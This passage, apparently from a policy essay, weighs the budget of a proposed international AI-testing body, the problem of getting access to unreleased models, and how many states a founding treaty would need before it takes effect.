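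A body designed for a budget of $122 million could do useful work. The British institute would have about that much if its extra £120 million were spread over four years. The cost would not be a serious problem for richer members. Germany would pay at most $24 million, less than a tenth of what it pays CERN.

The body's main problem would still be access to unreleased models. Companies might grant access to protect their sales in Europe, but they might withdraw it when a test went badly.

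The founders would also have to decide how many states must join before the treaty takes effect. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a similar threshold for AI laboratories, whose promises to halt work would become binding only once enough of them had signed. If the treaty required the United States and China, either could prevent the body from opening by not joining. If it required only enough states to provide the $122 million, the body could open sooner, but most of the models it needed to test before release would be in countries that had not joined.
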